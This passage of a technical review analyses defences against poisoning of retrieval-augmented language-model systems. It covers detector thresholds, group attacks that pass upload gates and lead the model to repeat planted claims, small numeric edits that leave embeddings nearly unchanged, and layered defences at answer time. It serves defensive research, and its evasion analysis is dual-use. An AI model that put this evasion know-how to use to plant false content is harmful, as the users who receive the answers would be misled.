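Testing whether a defence protects users also requires examining the answers. Dahal and Xiong recommend comparing four answers to each question, with and without poison and with and without the defence, because a defence can introduce errors as well as prevent them. In one of their tests, TrustRAG removed the attacker's claim from 20 of 100 answers to poisoned questions but added it to 20 others, so it appeared to have no net benefit. When they read the 40 answers, they found 16 real improvements and 6 real failures. In the other 14 apparent failures, the model had mentioned the false claim to question or reject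 it.

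## Attacks that a fixed set of queries misses

When a larger number of ordinary queries retrieve a poisoned document, its QPD falls but its hub score rises, so evading one detector makes it harder to evade the other. This tradeoff severely limits what one document can do if the sensitive queries cover the attacked subject. A group of documents can still succeed because each can look harmless on its own.

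### Escaping two thresholds at once

Let s be the share of sensitive queries that retrieve a document, and b the share of benign queries that do. The document's QPD is s/(s + b), which stays at or below a threshold t only if

b ≥ s(1 − t)/t

A hub detector with threshold h flags the document if b exceeds h, so escaping that detector requires b ≤ h. Both conditions can hold only if s(1 − t)/t ≤ h, which means

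s ≤ ht/(1 − t)

Suppose t is 0.9 and h is 0.0007, the threshold of Pathak and Sharma's admission gate. The limit is then 0.0007 × 0.9/0.1 = 0.0063, or about 0.6% of sensitive queries. If 18% of sensitive queries retrieve a document, at least 2% of benign queries would also have to retrieve it for it to escape QPD. That is nearly 30 times the hub threshold. The attacks that Thornton adapted to hybrid retrieval might have escaped QPD in this way, but the hub detector would have flagged them easily.

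The table gives the largest share of sensitive queries that can retrieve a document without either detector flagging it.

| QPD threshold t | Hub threshold of 0.07% | Hub threshold of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 0.28% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 0.63% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 6.9% | 99% |

An operator who raises both thresholds to reduce false alarms can therefore lose nearly all of the protection.

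The same limit applies to genuine documents. In the earlier example with 20 sensitive and 100 benign queries, one benign hit would lower the QPD of the obscure page D from 1 to 0.83, but it would also raise b to 1%, above the hub threshold of 0.07%. Together, the two detectors would therefore flag every document that any sensitive query returns, up to 200 documents if each query returns 10. They would catch every attack that reaches a sensitive query, but reviewers would have to read all the flagged documents.

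Larger query sets leave the attacker a little room to evade detection. Suppose the operator uses 500 sensitive queries and takes the gate's 5,571 sentinels as the benign set. A document with two sensitive hits and three benign ones has a QPD of 0.88 and a hub score of 0.05%, so it escapes both detectors. Two hits may be enough for an attacker interested in one question.

The derivation assumes, above all, that the sensitive set includes the attacked subject. If no sensitive query is close to the target question, s is zero however often real users retrieve the document. Xu and colleagues found that even queries on the right topic often fail to retrieve the poisoned document if they differ from the target question. The derivation also assumes that both detectors use the same benign queries, retriever and k, and that the measured shares are accurate. It treats each document separately, so ten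 documents that each reach a different 0.6% of the sensitive queries could together reach 6%. No published study appears to have tested the two thresholds together.

### Groups that pass the gate one document at a time

In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, published in August 2026, Pathak and Sharma attacked their own gate with small groups of documents. Few sentinels would retrieve any one of these documents, but together they filled the results for a chosen question. Groups of ten took an average of 9.96 of the top ten places, and the gate admitted all ten documents in 99% of cases. The attacker needs about as many documents as there are places in the results, regardless of corpus size.

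They also wrote the planted documents as fluent text and connected the corpus to a language model. The model repeated the planted claim for 88% of target questions and never did so without them. A perplexity filter set to flag 1% of clean text flagged none of the planted documents.

Checking uploads as a group helped but did not keep out every planted document. Pathak and Sharma added one test for documents that closely resemble each other and another for documents that the same sentinels would retrieve. With both in place, an average of 4.5 planted documents still passed every check and reached the top ten. Allowing more false positives, up to a rate of 10%, made no difference. The gate could have kept out the remaining documents only by flagging every genuine upload of several documents on one topic.

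When the researchers cut the number of reference queries from 5,570 to 1,114, the share of the top ten results that the attack took undetected doubled from 44% to 88%. Adding queries therefore reduces the damage, but it didn't eliminate it in any test. On a second corpus of general web text, 7.8 planted documents got through.

In a comparison of five embedding models, with new sentinels and thresholds for each, 7.6 to 9.3 documents got through. One of these models was also used in the main test, where 4.5 documents got through, compared with 8.8 in this comparison. The number that get through evidently depends a great deal on how the operator sets up the defence.

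### The proof and its premises

A group of documents planted for a rarely asked question can look like the dozen similar documents a company might upload when it launches a product. Few reference queries retrieve the planted documents, and few would retrieve the company's, because nobody has asked about the product yet. The two groups differ in whether many users will want the documents, which nobody knows at the time of upload.

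Pathak and Sharma turn this into a formal limit, their Proposition 1, which has four premises:

1. The detector uses only the embeddings of documents uploaded together and a fixed set of reference queries. It has no information about the target question, users' demand for the subject or the source of the documents.
2. The attack and the genuine upload contain the same number of documents, so size does not distinguish them.
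3. The detector's decision depends only on that information, apart from any random choice it makes. A rule that scores one document at a time also qualifies, if we count an upload as flagged whenever the rule flags any document in it.
4. The attacker can choose the version of the attack that most resembles genuine uploads.

The first three premises give

recall − false-positive rate ≤ TV

Here TV is the total variation distance between attack uploads and genuine uploads. It is the largest difference between the two kinds of upload in the probability of any one event, such as "at least four sentinels would retrieve one of these documents". TV is 0 if the two kinds are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. If TV is 0.03 and the detector flags 1% of genuine uploads, it can catch at most 4% of attacks. Under the fourth premise, the attacker can make TV as small as the available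 attacks allow.

The inequality is a standard result about statistical tests and holds for any detection problem. It seriously limits detection only if TV is close to zero. Pathak and Sharma support that condition with an experiment and a geometric argument but do not prove it.

### How alike attacks and genuine uploads are

They trained a classifier on thousands of attack and genuine uploads, using every feature they thought a detector could compute at that stage. It separated attacks from existing documents with an AUROC of 1.00, even when those documents came from niche topics that the sentinels covered poorly.

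They then made a harder set of genuine uploads by taking groups of real documents on one topic and moving their embeddings to places where an attack could pass the gate. The classifier's AUROC for separating attacks from these uploads was 0.46, no better than chance. With the false-positive rate set at 1% on a mixed stream of genuine uploads, it caught 4.2% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of the relocated uploads.

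The result therefore depends on how often genuine uploads resemble the relocated ones. If nearly all the false alarms came from such uploads, the published rates imply that they made up about a quarter of the genuine stream (1%/3.8%), and catching every attack would mean flagging all of them. If they made up only 1% of the stream, a detector could flag them all, catch nearly every attack and still have a false-positive rate of about 1%.

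Documents on a completely new subject would plausibly land in these places, since reference queries written earlier wouldn't cover that subject. The study does not measure how often this happens, but an operator could estimate it by checking how many past uploads would have looked like the relocated ones when they arrived.

A classifier's failure also doesn't prove that TV is small. TV is the most by which any detector's recall can exceed its false-positive rate, so a weak classifier's small advantage is only a lower bound on TV. A better classifier might find a difference that this one missed. The experiment is still good evidence that uploads of this kind are hard to tell apart.

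### Detecting attacks from live demand

Pathak and Sharma's alternative runs once users start asking questions. It checks how many of a query's results are new to the corpus, and how many different queries retrieve the same group of new documents. Genuine documents on a new subject should appear in the results for many different questions, while a planted group appears for essentially only the target question.

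They tested this with attacks on 300 questions and 300 genuine uploads of new documents. The detector caught every attack at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 4.2% for the best classifier at upload. It also raised no alarm for the 714 ordinary queries that retrieved genuine new documents.

This is a large improvement, but the test probably makes the task look easier than it is. If each of the 714 queries retrieved documents from one genuine upload, the average upload had only 2.4 queries, compared with one for an attack. A genuine page about a rare fault in an old product might also have just one query. The two detectors' false-positive rates aren't strictly comparable, because the classifier flags uploads and the demand detector apparently flags queries.

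Pathak and Sharma acknowledge several weaknesses in their detector. The signal is weaker if real users often ask the targeted question or if the planted documents serve several popular questions. It fades as the documents age, and anyone who can send queries to the system could create false demand. The detector also needs access to recent queries and upload times.

Documents also remain available while the detector waits for demand. Xu and colleagues tested a deadline that shortens this period by hiding any document the system has not verified in time. When the verifier had a backlog, the deadline reduced the median number of poisoned retrievals from 34 to 7. Verifying every document before users could retrieve it avoided this exposure, but new clean documents then took 6.3 seconds to appear instead of about 3 milliseconds. A deadline does not combine well with demand-based detection, though,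 because a document on a rare subject may go months without a question, leaving no demand to measure.

Kumar and Sahaym cite the proof as the reason to screen documents when a user submits a query, because the detector can then use that query. But many such filters judge only the documents retrieved for that one query and keep no record of which other queries retrieve them. When Kumar and Sahaym adapted an attack to their own trained scorer, 97.7% of the poisoned documents got past it.

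### Does the proof apply to QPD?

Neither paper by Pathak and Sharma appears to discuss QPD, so whether the proof covers it has to be inferred from the definitions. The proof seems to cover QPD with two fixed query sets if the operator runs it on new uploads with embedding search. The queries then serve as sentinels, and labelling them "sensitive" or "benign" in advance adds no information about real demand.

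Scanning the whole corpus with QPD shouldn't change this. The existing documents are the same whether the new group is genuine or planted, so they can't help distinguish the two beyond what the new documents' embeddings show.

| Version of QPD | Information beyond fixed queries and embeddings | Does the proof seem to apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed query sets, embedding search | None | Yes |
| Benign queries from a log that predates the documents | None about demand for the new documents | Yes |
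| Fixed query sets, hybrid search | The documents' words | Not formally |
| Queries logged after the documents arrived | Demand for the new documents | No |

Hybrid search falls outside the formal statement because it compares words as well as embeddings. Pathak and Sharma leave open whether their attack would work against it.

A detector covered by the proof can still flag attacks. If the sensitive set includes the target question, the planted documents may well have a QPD of 1, but so will genuine new documents that the same queries retrieve. When attacks and genuine uploads are nearly indistinguishable, a threshold that catches 90% of attacks must also flag nearly 90% of those uploads. The account-recovery guide is a simple example, since it has the same record as a poisoned page.

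Thornton assumes that the defender has query logs, so QPD could be adapted to use live demand. The proof would not apply to that version, but the formula might not make good use of the extra information. If the operator counts users' versions of the target question as benign, each one that retrieves the poison lowers the poison's score. The formula also ignores the demand-based detector's two signals, a document's age and the number of different questions that retrieve it. Thornton's proposed check for sudden rises in retrieval is closer to that detector but is untested.

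MEMSAD, the check on an AI agent's new memories, compares each entry with a rolling log of users' queries. Users sent those queries before the entry existed, so the queries can't show demand for it, and the proof probably applies to MEMSAD too. Gowda's detection guarantee also fails if a user working with the attacker has filled the log with misleading queries.

### Checking where documents come from

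The proof also doesn't cover detectors that use information about a document's source. Two groups of documents with identical embeddings can come from different people, and the operator may have good reason to trust only one group. But many corpora accept material from forums, websites or customers whose identity the operator can't verify. In their study of the gate, Pathak and Sharma calculated that rejecting every document from an untrusted source would keep the false-positive rate at or below 1% only if at least 99% of harmless documents came from already trusted sources.

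*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested several layers of defence for a system that answers questions about building rules. The most effective layer excluded any document whose hash was not on an approved list, and it stopped all poison from reaching the model as retrieved passages. But this filter can't distinguish poisoned new documents from genuine new amendments, which users of building rules need most. It also did not cover the descriptions in the system's graph, which records the things the documents mention and how they are related. Every attack that still succeeded came through those descriptions.

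A trusted account can also upload poison or alter a genuine page. Patil changed a tax deduction in a passage from $15,000 to $65,000 and found that the embeddings of the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.9998. Almost the same queries would retrieve both versions, so their QPDs would be almost identical. Live logs would not help, because users' queries would retrieve the altered page about as often as they retrieved the genuine one.

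Finding such a change requires checking the figure itself. Patil's system extracts amounts and percentages from each document and compares them with the same figures in other sources. It detected all 430 attacks that Patil generated from US tax documents, while defences based on embeddings missed 79% to 90% of them. However, it works only for numbers, and only if another source gives the correct figure.

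### Checks when the system answers

Some defences try to keep retrieved poison out of the answer. RobustRAG has the language model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers, so that a few bad passages can't determine the result. This works only if most of the passages are sound. Pathak and Sharma point out that their attack can take all ten places, leaving no sound passages.

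*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) screens documents on arrival, ranks retrieved passages partly by trust, and compares answers from three language models made by different companies. It reduced the success rate of the standard PoisonedRAG attack on 2.68 million passages from 79% to 1%.

An attacker who adapted to the first screen got all 500 tested documents past it. The attack then succeeded 62% of the time with the full system, compared with 56% with no defence. On a second set of questions, it succeeded 85% of the time with the full system and 86% with no defence, so the two remaining layers gave almost no protection once the first had failed.

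On two of the three corpora, the later layers failed when poisoned passages made up about 21% and 25% of those retrieved, well short of a majority. On the third, the limit was about 56%. In the main test, attack success was 13% when one in five passages was poisoned and 42% when two in five were.

Comparing models helped less than one might expect because all three read the same passages. In one test, their agreement reached 0.96 while the attack succeeded nearly 99% of the time. An operator who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have trusted the false answers most. A useful check at this stage needs evidence from outside the retrieved passages, such as an official document that an attacker can't edit.

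Filtering out poisoned passages can also leave the model with no passages. Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's released filter on the standard attack with five retrieved passages per question. All five were poisoned for 86 of the 100 questions, and the filter returned no passages for 84. In those cases the filter kept the false claims from the model, but users would still get no answer from the corpus, which may be enough for some attackers.
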